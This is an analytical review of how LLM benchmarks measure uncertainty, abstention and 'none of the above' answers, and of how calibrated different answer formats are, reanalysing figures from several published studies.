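On UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, steering and the fixed bonus lost about the same number of right answers, but steering caught more of the unanswerable questions. The last two columns come from a benchmark that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. A pair counts only if the model handles both correctly. Steering did best when the question did not fit the image. Steering also helped Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, decline flawed mathematics problems. The share it correctly declined rose from 71% to 88%, while its accuracy on the sound problems fell only from 71% to 69%.

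When the correct answer was missing from the list, however, steering did worse than the fixed bonus, and a cutoff on the model's ordinary confidence did better than both. Hasanov and colleagues had included questions with the right answer removed when they searched for the features, so a lack of suitable examples does not explain this. They suggest that the image and question still indicate a definite answer in these cases, so the problem appears only when the model compares that answer with the list.

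## Do benchmarks with these options mismeasure uncertainty?

Some benchmarks count an added option as an answer that the model could not rule out. Others reward the model for choosing it, or use it to replace an answer that the model may have memorized. The resulting scores have names such as uncertainty, humility and metacognition, but they often depend as much on the test's design as on the model's ability to assess its own knowledge.

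### Uncertainty as the size of a set

In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested nine families of open models on five tasks. Every question had four substantive options plus "I don't know" and "none of the above", neither of which was ever correct.

They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers instead of one. The sets have to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%, so a model that needs larger sets to reach this rate is more uncertain. The simpler of the two versions they used works like this:

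1. Set aside half of the questions for calibration and record the model's option probabilities on them.
2. Score each calibration question as 1 minus the probability of the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one about 90% of the way up as the threshold. (With 99 questions, it is the 90th lowest.)
4. On each remaining question, put every option into the set whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.
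5. Average the number of options per set.

A threshold of 0.88 puts every option with a probability of at least 0.12 in the set. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (2025), a benchmark of clinical questions, option B has a probability of 0.90 and no other option has more than 0.05, so the set contains only B.

Now suppose that a model gives each of the two added options 0.15 on every question and takes this from the other four in proportion:

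| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" | "None of the above" | Lowest probability admitted | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | | 0.120 | 3 |
| Six options | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.084 | 5 |

The right answers on the calibration questions also lose 30% of their probability, so the threshold for entering the set falls from 0.12 to 0.084. A, B and C stay in the set and D stays out, but the two added options now enter. The set grows from three options to five, although the odds among the four answers are the same and the set is no more likely to contain the right one.

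Probability on "I don't know" can itself be a sign of uncertainty if the model gives that option more probability on the questions it finds hard. But in this example the option gets 0.15 on every question, and even a question on which the model is nearly certain of A would go from one option to three.

An appendix to the current version of the paper shows that the models rarely chose the added options. Averaged over the five tasks, no model chose "I don't know" on more than 2.5% of questions or "none of the above" on more than 1.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the options do not significantly affect the accuracy of the evaluation. But an option can enter a prediction set without being the model's first choice. On a task about summaries of documents, InternLM-7B's sets contained 4.47 options on average. Only four options could be right, so an average of at least 0.47 options per set were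 added ones that could not be. A model with no information about the answers, but which excluded the two added options, would have needed an average of only 3.6 options to include the right answer 90% of the time.

The paper's best-known finding is that a more accurate model can be less certain. It gives four pairs of models as striking cases, and all four reverse when the two options are removed:

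| Task | Models | Accuracy | Set size, six options | Set size, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen-7B / Llama-2-7B | 55% / 46% | 3.26 / 3.20 | 2.78 / 3.45 |
| Common sense | Qwen-14B / Yi-6B | 91% / 77% | 2.02 / 1.88 | 1.54 / 1.77 |
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B / MPT-7B | 44% / 24% | 3.63 / 3.59 | 3.13 / 3.75 |
| Summaries | InternLM-7B / Falcon-7B | 34% / 25% | 4.47 / 3.92 | 3.69 / 3.77 |

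With four options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets every time.

The other version of conformal prediction also contributed. It scores a question by adding up probabilities from the most likely option down to the right answer, and the reported sizes average the two versions. Under the simpler version alone, three of the four pairs were in the expected order even with six options. On the common-sense task, Qwen-14B's sets averaged 1.01 options under the simpler version and 3.03 under the other. Those larger sets contained the right answer 99% of the time, against a target of 90%, so they were larger than necessary.

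A more accurate model can still be less certain. Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension but had larger prediction sets with both six options (1.90 against 1.74) and four (1.52 against 1.41). For the weakest models, the added options made the sets slightly smaller, so no fixed correction would work for all the published figures. Set size is still used to measure uncertainty, for example in *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering. The measure is sound enough if the evaluator counts only options that could be right.

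### Rewarding the catch-all

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about photographs. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and discarded 45% of the drafts. Each question has five options. The last is "none of the above", which is correct for 14.57% of the questions.

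Of the 27 models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 77.3%, but it chose the catch-all on only 52% of the questions where it was right. Accuracy combines two abilities here. If *s* is the share of questions whose right answer is the catch-all, *H* the model's accuracy on those and *R* its accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = *s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *R*

Each request contained a single question, so the models had no way to notice *s* and adjust to it. Their measured rates therefore give a fair idea of how they would have scored if the benchmark had used another share:

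| Share where the catch-all is right | 0% | 14.57% (actual) | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 77.3% | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 59.6% |

The same 27 models rank differently depending on how often the catch-all is the right answer. Qwen3-VL-235B ranks second at the actual share, but would rank first if the catch-all were never right, third if it were right 25% of the time and sixth at 50%. Cambrian-8B, a small open model, goes from 26th place to fifth.

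Tong and colleagues also report a "humility score" that does not depend on the share of questions where the catch-all is right. It averages how often the model chooses the catch-all when that option is right and how often the model avoids it when another answer is right. The score still rewards willingness to choose the catch-all. Cambrian scores 68.3, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B at 66.5, but Cambrian also chose the catch-all on 29% of the questions where another answer was right, compared with 1.6% for Qwen.

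A measure from signal detection theory, *d*′, separates how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart from how often it picks the catch-all. It converts the model's rate of choosing the catch-all on each kind of question into a position on a normal curve, then takes the distance between the two positions. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart gets 0 however often it picks the option. Cambrian's *d*′ is about 1.0 and Qwen's is about 1.8, so by this measure Qwen is much better at recognizing when nothing on the list fits, despite its lower humility score.

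The same thing happened when the researchers told 20 open models to choose the catch-all if the visual evidence was insufficient. The average humility score rose from 60.3 to 63.1, while *d*′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02. The instruction made the models more likely to choose the option but no better at identifying when it was correct.

People's advantage over the models seems to come partly from a greater willingness to choose the catch-all. Five annotators chose it on 67.5% of the questions where it was right, and Gemini 3 Flash on 52.5% of the same questions. Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options considerably more reliably than any of the models. But the annotators also chose the catch-all wrongly more often, on 7.6% of the other questions against Gemini's 3.3%, and these averages give a *d*′ of about 1.9 for both. The average open model was far behind, at about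 0.6. Each annotator saw only eight ordinary questions of this type, so the comparison is rough.

"Humility" may also be the wrong word for what HumbleBench measures. In one of its pictures, a loaf of bread lies on a table, and a model reports one sandwich instead of choosing "none of the above". Someone who sees the loaf clearly is certain that it isn't a sandwich. Rejecting the other options therefore requires seeing the picture accurately and being willing to choose "none of the above", and has little to do with being aware of one's own doubt.

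Another test replaces each photograph with random noise and accepts only "none of the above" as a good reply. The open models chose it 54% of the time. An abstention option would suit this case better, because noise gives the model no grounds for ruling out the listed answers, such as that the sky is blue or grey.

MetaMedQA applies similar ideas to medicine. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models noticed when the right answer was missing, whether they recognized questions that were unanswerable from the information given, and how accurate they were at different levels of confidence. The models consistently gave confident answers when the right answer was missing.

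Griot and colleagues note that the result for missing answers comes from only 115 of the benchmark's 1,373 questions, or about 8%. A model that never chose the catch-all would lose at most about 8 points of overall accuracy, so it could score high on MetaMedQA while getting all of these questions wrong. The small sample also gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), which reanalyzes the benchmark with two OpenAI models, argues that "metacognition" is not a single ability and that a model may be good at noticing a missing answer, detecting an unanswerable question or placing its confidence well without being good at all three.

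### Testing for memorization

*None of the Others* and a much-discussed medical study replaced correct answers with a "none of the above" option to distinguish reasoning from memorization. The argument is that a model may remember the answer to a question it saw during training. If that answer is removed, a model that relied on memory will struggle, while one that reasons will recognize that none of the remaining answers fits.

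The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that, in the medical study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was now the only correct option. Only 68 questions passed, so replacement tests that skip this check may include flawed questions. The study tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, and required all of them to reason step by step, according to PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* The models struggled with the altered questions. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi says the test was based on the hypothesis that clinical decisions involve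 reasoning "that couldn't be solved through pattern matching alone".

A model can reason correctly and still fail to choose "none of the above," as GPT-3.5 often did on Song and colleagues' mathematics problems.

The random-replacement tests of Elhady and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy models could lose through reluctance to choose the catch-all. A model that reasoned exactly as before but never chose the catch-all would lose a quarter of its right answers on four-option questions, because the catch-all replaces the correct option in a quarter of them. The 18 models averaged 70.8% on the original benchmarks, so reluctance alone could lower their scores by up to 17.7 points, and the actual drop was 12.2. The true ceiling is below 17.7 because some questions have more than four options and others were left unaltered, but reluctance could plausibly account for most or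 all of the average loss.

It can't account for every model's loss. Qwen2.5-7B started at 74.7%, so it could explain a loss of at most 18.7 points, but the model lost 19.7. Some of that loss must have another cause, such as the model choosing the catch-all when a listed answer was right. The loss also moved Qwen2.5-7B far down the ranking. It trailed Llama-3.1-70B by 2 points on the original questions and by 12 on the altered ones.

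A model can also fail a replacement test without having memorized the answers. The HumbleBench questions were newly written, so the earliest models tested on them are very unlikely to have memorized the answers, yet they still avoided "none of the above".

A cleaner test for memorization would leave the catch-all out. In a medical question, the experimenter could change the patient's symptoms so that a different listed diagnosis becomes correct. A model that had memorized the original answer would tend to stick with it. To test for reluctance, the experimenter could first ask each question without any list, keep the ones the model answers correctly, and then offer it a list from which that answer is missing. A model that has just written the right diagnosis and now picks a wrong one has not lost its medical knowledge. (It may have recited the diagnosis from memory, which is why both tests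 are needed.)

### The same questions in three formats

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* has the best evidence on how much of a model's failure to reject a list of options with no right answer comes from the format. It tested the same eleven models on the same questions, with the same answers removed, in three formats. The questions were about long articles and came from the QuALITY benchmark. They came in groups of five per article, with the right answer removed from two of the five.

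In the pooled format, the model gets all five questions at once and a single list of their remaining options. For each question, it must either choose an option it hasn't used for another question or write "none". In the other two formats, it gets one question at a time with three options. In one, the instructions allow it to reply "none", and in the other, the list includes a fourth option, "None of these answers is correct."

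The first three columns below give the share of unanswerable questions the model answered. The last two give the share of answerable questions it declined, which the paper reports for two of the formats.

| | False answers, pooled | False answers, "none" in instructions | False answers, "none" on the list | Wrongly declined, pooled | Wrongly declined, "none" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
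| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 30% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68% | 50% | 34% | 8% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 58% | 55% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 81% | 56% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 78% | 52% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 93% | 38% | 3% | 27% |
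| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 58% | 52% | 6% | 14% |

On average, the models gave false answers to 76% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled format, 57% with "none" in the instructions and 38% with "none" on the list. Depending on the format, a benchmark could accurately report that Qwen3-8B makes up an answer either 46% or nearly 100% of the time.

The ranking also changes, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from tenth of the eleven when only the instructions mention "none" to fifth when the list includes it. Gemma 3 27B gives more false answers than Qwen2.5-7B in the second format, but it is better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B chose "none" on 62% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.9. Gemma chose it on 45% and 9%, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.2.

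The two single-question formats are the fairest to compare because both include three concrete options and instructions on when "none" is the right reply. Listing "none" as an option helped every model on QuALITY, some by a large margin. The effect was less consistent on RACE, a set of school reading tests, where Qwen3-32B gave about 50% false answers in both formats while Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 82% to 19%. Because the paper does not report how often models wrongly declined questions in the instruction format, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater willingness to choose "none".

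The pooled format is also harder because its list contains the answers to other questions about the same article, which make tempting wrong answers. The paper measured this effect with nothing removed from the list, by subtracting each model's pooled accuracy from its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. The paper calls this difference "elimination credit", because a model can score on an ordinary list by ruling out a few options written for that one question.

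The length of the list does not explain the lower accuracy on pooled questions. Five models averaged 76% on ordinary multiple choice and 60% on the normal pooled lists, but 84% when the researchers replaced the wrong options in the pooled lists with right answers from unrelated articles. Some pooled options did answer more than one question. Three screening models flagged 7.5% of the questions for this, and leaving out the affected groups changed the results only modestly.

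Accuracy was a poor guide to how often a model gave false answers to unanswerable questions. In the pooled format, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored 75% on the answerable questions, but Flash gave false answers to 28% of the unanswerable ones and Flash-Lite to 70%. All of the models had to answer with little or no written reasoning, so these false-answer rates might be lower in normal use. The paper's recommendation to always report an abstention rate with the format that produced it is hard to dispute.

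### Open-ended questions

A benchmark can also omit answer options. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of 3,000 questions that models answer in their own words, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models have no options to eliminate and no "none of the above" to avoid, but they can still decline to answer, so their willingness to abstain matters just as much.

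Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's incorrect or declined questions that it answered incorrectly. In September 2026 this rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in late October. Leading models evidently differ widely in how readily they guess.

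The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 84 |
| Second model | 40 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 22 |

The second model has half the first model's hallucination rate but gives three times as many wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether a model declines the questions it would have got wrong or simply declines often.

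The last column shows another of the firm's measures, the AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis explains that the index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize refusals. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 point per mistake, or a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. A user who would penalize mistakes much more heavily might rank the models differently.

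### When nothing on the list is right

It is reasonable for tests to include a catch-all because real lists sometimes lack the right answer. A company receives letters that fit none of its categories, and some lists of diagnoses in the rheumatology study did not include the patient's disease. For the user, a model that always picks a specific option is dangerous in such settings, whether the cause is poor reasoning, poor visual perception or a bias against the last option. A benchmark that never requires the catch-all does not measure this weakness.

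This defense justifies testing the skill but not summarizing it in a single number. Users need the two rates, because the skill's value depends on how often the situation comes up and how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 documents, 20 of which belong to no listed type, and the models choose the catch-all as often as they did on HumbleBench. Qwen3-VL-235B would catch 7 of the 20 and wrongly reject 15 of the other documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 10 or 11 but wrongly reject 48. If a misfiled document costs $20 and a review costs $2, as in the earlier example, missed documents and reviews would cost about $307 with either model, not counting mix-ups between the listed types. If 100 of the 1,000 documents belonged to no listed type, Gemini would cost about $260 less than Qwen.

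## Which answer formats give more faithful confidence?

A program that either files a document or sends it to a reviewer needs a confidence estimate it can act on. The estimate is faithful if it is calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones. It should also be stable, so that adding an option changes it only as much as is justified, and coherent, so that the probabilities of "this is an invoice" and "this is not an invoice" sum to 1.

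A format can have some of these properties without the rest. If 60% of a company's documents are invoices, a model that gives "invoice" 0.6 and "not an invoice" 0.4 for every document is calibrated, stable and coherent. But its scores are useless for separating invoices from other documents, because they are always the same.

### Lists, with and without a catch-all

When the right answer is on the list, a model's probabilities for the listed options can be very well calibrated. Deußer and colleagues pooled about 280,000 of Jev's list answers from 22 datasets and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028, compared with 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.208 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Jev's calibration was worst where its accuracy was low. On Emotion, a set of short texts with noisy labels taken from hashtags, its accuracy was 58.5% and its ECE was 0.279.

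Jev's confidence is also a good guide to which answers are right. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests with 77 possible labels, Jev got 79.7% right overall and 96.3% right on the half where it was most confident. Even on Emotion, accuracy rose to 73.3% on the most confident half.

Nearly all of these lists contained the right answer, so the results do not apply to lists without one. On Munot's lists of random software tools, three decision models had an average confidence of at least 0.74 in useless answers.

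One of the 22 datasets, CLINC150, has a catch-all. It contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the answer list has 150 types of request plus an "out of scope" option. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that fitted no type, and 94.1% of its "out of scope" answers were right. Its accuracy was 92.1% on the other requests and 89.5% overall. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly rejected only about 1% of the requests that did fit. The rates of correct and wrong rejection give a *d*′ of about 3, well above the figure of about 1.9 for Gemini 3 Flash on HumbleBench. Jev's ECE on CLINC150 was 0.025, so confidence can be well calibrated overall on a long list with a catch-all.

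However, requests that fit none of the 150 types are probably easier to reject than a list of near misses. Deußer and colleagues also did not run CLINC150 without the catch-all option, so their results don't show whether that option changed the odds among the other answers.

### Yes/no questions

Jev's yes/no probabilities were less well calibrated than its list probabilities, and whether they were too high or too low depended on how the questions were used. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question per text, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, but "yes" was right 51.8% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052.

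On datasets with a separate question for each of many labels, Jev erred in the other direction. It gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied, and the ECE was 0.168. At that average, a text with 28 possible emotions would get almost six of them, when one or two is normal. Jev answers each question separately, so its probability for one emotion doesn't take the other 27 into account.

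The ranking was still good. A text with a given label scored higher than a text without it 87% of the time for emotions and 99% of the time for unfair clauses in terms of service. Moving the cutoffs therefore helped a lot. Replacing the 0.5 cutoff with cutoffs tuned on other examples raised Jev's F1, a measure that penalizes both missed labels and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75 on the unfair clauses. The median tuned cutoff for emotions was 0.86.

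These comparisons between question types also involve different tasks. A fairer test asks about the same item in several ways.

### Ten linked questions

Li and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical studies. Each item had three possible labels, and the questions stated that exactly one applied. For the sentences, the labels were that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models answered ten questions about each item:

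- Is the label X? (once for each of the three labels)
- Is the label not X? (three times)
- Is the label one of the other two? (three times)
- Which label applies?

Probability theory constrains how the ten answers relate to each other, so the test can reveal errors without an answer key. Li and colleagues gave the test to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, and read Qwen's probabilities from the first token of its reply. For the first two kinds of question, they also had Qwen state its probabilities in writing.

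| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which a statement and its negation miss a sum of 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum for the three labels asked about one at a time | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

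Jev was the most coherent on negation. On pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities were similar for the original statement, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen by 0.257, so more extreme answers don't explain Jev's advantage. Random variation between repeated calls would produce a miss of only about 0.013, so it doesn't fully explain Jev's errors. Jev missed by more when it was unsure, with an average miss of 0.142 when its answer to the original statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

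The errors in Qwen's two columns run in opposite directions, even though both columns cover the same questions. Qwen's stated probabilities had large errors less often than Jev's, but those errors were larger. The probabilities were also coarse, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of the answers. A cutoff between 0.90 and 0.94 isn't useful if the model never states a number in that range.

Jev's sum of 1.14 shows that yes/no questions also produce errors. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the average probability of a single label should be 1/3, but Jev gave 0.380. Its average for the negated statements was almost exactly right. Dividing the three "yes" probabilities by their sum didn't bring them closer to the list probabilities. The average difference was 0.091 before this step and 0.096 after it.

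In the test, Jev also showed under-additivity, the error that CORE reduces. It gave "X or Y" a probability 0.137 lower than the sum of its probabilities for X and Y. About 0.094 of this gap comes from the separate probabilities being too high, and only 0.043 from the probability for "X or Y" being too low. So a gap like this does not by itself show that a model undervalues groups of answers.

Li and colleagues point out that confidence estimates can be coherent without being informative. A model that always gave 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation would pass every coherence check, whatever the items were. Jev's and Qwen's estimates did carry some information about the items, since their top single labels matched the reference label on 63.8% and 56.3% of items, compared with the 1/3 expected from random guessing.

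### Questions with exact probabilities

When two formats give different probabilities for the same event, at least one is wrong, but identifying which requires knowing the true probability. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) generated 1,000 small populations described by counts and evidence, so they could calculate the exact probability of an event. They asked about each event both as a yes/no question and as a two-option list.

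In one case the true probability was 0.694, but Jev gave 0.84 in the yes/no format and 0.97 in the list format. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and referring the case to a person as a loss of 0.10, a program should act alone only when the probability is above 0.9. It would therefore refer this case after the yes/no question but act alone after the list, and acting alone has an expected loss of 0.31. Across all 1,000 events, the two formats differed by 0.194 on average and led to different actions in 32.8% of cases. These results are for version 1.13 of Jev. The gap has probably narrowed in version 1.14, which made far smaller errors on lists in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

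Agreement between formats doesn't prove that either is accurate. For Kev-4B, the two formats differed by only 0.063, but their average error was 0.294. Jev's formats differed by three times as much, but their average error was smaller, at 0.186. If two answers about the same event are 0.2 apart, their average error must be at least 0.1, because the true value cannot be close to both. The difference between formats therefore accounts for about half of Jev's error and a tenth of Kev's. The rest is common to both formats, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

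Averaging the two formats is not a reliable fix. When each referral counted as a loss of 0.10, Jev's expected loss was 0.097 with the yes/no question, 0.171 with the list, and 0.099 with the average of the two. Referring every case would have given a loss of 0.100.

Zhou and colleagues tested 13 decision models on three kinds of problem with exact answers to see whether one format is reliably better. The problems involved bags of colored tokens, distributions of star ratings, and the point at which customers became angry in a set of chats. The table gives the average error for five models, with yes/no questions first and the list second.

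| | Bags | Star ratings | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.001 / 0.161 | 0.000 / 0.160 | 0.000 / 0.154 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.030 / 0.037 | 0.038 / 0.040 | 0.041 / 0.042 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.136 / 0.224 | 0.178 / 0.235 | 0.399 / 0.262 |
| Liquid d1-ultra | 0.056 / 0.071 | 0.091 / 0.062 | 0.094 / 0.065 |
| Microsoft's model | 0.122 / 0.109 | 0.155 / 0.079 | 0.191 / 0.040 |

GPT-6 Luna was nearly perfect on yes/no questions and poor on lists, while Microsoft's model did better on lists. For Liquid's two models, the better format depended on the problem.

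The more accurate format can also change from one run to the next. On the bags, d1-ultra was more accurate with yes/no questions in its first run. About 11 days later, Zhou and colleagues sent the same questions twice more under the same model name. In one run there was no clear difference between the formats, and in the other the model was more accurate with the list. They could not tell whether Liquid had changed the model or only the software that serves it. For most of the other models they retested, the order of the formats stayed the same.

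*Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* reports that, with cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.9, GPT-6 Luna's list probabilities led to the wrong decision 16.5% of the time. Ignoring the text and giving every listed option the same probability led to the wrong decision only 13.9% of the time. The paper calls such failures silent because nothing in an individual answer reveals them.

A format that is more accurate on calculated probabilities can be less accurate on human judgments. When the target was the share of 100 people who chose each label for a pair of sentences, GPT-6 Luna's average error was 0.306 with yes/no questions and 0.260 with the list. Replacing list probabilities with rescaled yes/no answers reduced the error of 10 of the 13 models on the bags but increased it for 5 of them on the human judgments. Making each model's list probabilities more or less extreme, using one number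 per model fitted to labeled examples of the same task, worked better and reduced the error of all 13.

### Stated confidence when a list appears

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models first answered freely, then chose from a list with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

| | Accuracy, no list | ECE, no list | Accuracy, with list | ECE, with list |
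|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 0.760 | 56% | 0.239 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.071 | 96% | 0.083 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 0.221 | 79% | 0.113 |

Listing four answer options greatly improved calibration on SimpleQA. Chhikara compares this to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But calibration improved mostly because the questions became easier. Accuracy rose by about 40 points in all three models, partly because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Average confidence fell much less. If a model is overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence fell from about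 83% to 79% for GPT-4o mini and by 6 to 9 points for the two Llama models.

GPT-4o's calibration got slightly worse on TriviaQA. Inflated confidence, which Chhikara gives as the cause, can be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o was wrong on only 4.5% of the questions when given a list, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.045 to an ECE of 0.083. The rest must come from answers whose confidence was too low.

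The prompt included a guarantee that the right answer was on the list, and the models almost never declined to answer. GPT-4o declined 7.9% of SimpleQA questions without a list and 0.02% with one. If the right answer were missing from the list, the same confidence of around 80% would apply to answers that were all wrong. The experiment did not include such questions.

### Sampling, and rating an answer afterwards

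*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compares several ways to get confidence estimates for the same open-ended questions. The first number in each cell is the ECE, and the second is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The first column averages four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| | Open models, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
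|---|---|---|---|
| List ten guesses and state a probability for each | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Answer, then judge whether the answer is correct | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.62 |
| Answer ten times and count matches | 0.21 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.75 |
| Judge the answer and its rivals separately, then rescale | 0.16 / 0.82 | 0.16 / 0.73 | 0.11 / 0.66 |
| Average of matching and rescaled judgments | 0.11 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.76 |

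Repeated sampling gave better confidence estimates than a single judgment of the finished answer, especially for the two larger models. But on TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B's calibration barely improved between 10 and 100 samples, because a model that keeps repeating a mistake looks confident no matter how many times it is sampled.

A model that rates its answer afterwards may also give high confidence to competing answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that knows nothing about an actor and gives 60% confidence to both "born in 1980" and "born in 1990". Total confidence across competing answers tended to be higher on questions the models got wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a related explanation by Seo and others, that ratings are overconfident because they depend too little on the answer the model gave.

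Wang and Stengel-Eskin's remedy is to have the model write plausible rivals, judge each one separately, and divide each confidence by the total, but only if the total is above 1. That condition matters when the list has no right answer. Suppose the question asks for Australia's capital, Canberra is not listed, and the model gives Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 and Perth 0.05. The total is 0.45, so the numbers stay as they are, and the remaining 0.55 is in effect the probability that the right answer is missing. Ordinary renormalization would divide by 0.45 anyway and raise Sydney to 0.67. They did not test their method on lists like this, but the experiment would be easy.

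### What trained confidence tracks

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics held out from the training set.

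The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they mostly tracked how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever answer the model favored. Yax and colleagues measure this concentration on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. If a model gives Sydney 0.97 and the other three cities 0.01 each, the concentration is 0.88 but the probability of the right answer is 0.01. On medical questions, one trained model's confidence correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong answer.

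When an item has no valid option, confidence trained in this way would probably stay high if the model concentrates its probability on one wrong answer, such as Sydney when Canberra is missing. Yax and colleagues did not test such items, and their models were small and answered without written reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which most of a model's remaining errors had low confidence after calibration training. How far the test questions are from the training data may explain part of the difference.

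### The formats compared

The table below collects these results and those from earlier sections. The list and yes/no rows mostly describe Jev, and the last three rows mostly describe general language models on open-ended questions, so numbers from the two groups are not directly comparable.

| | Calibrated | Stable when the list changes | Coherent | Ranks right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
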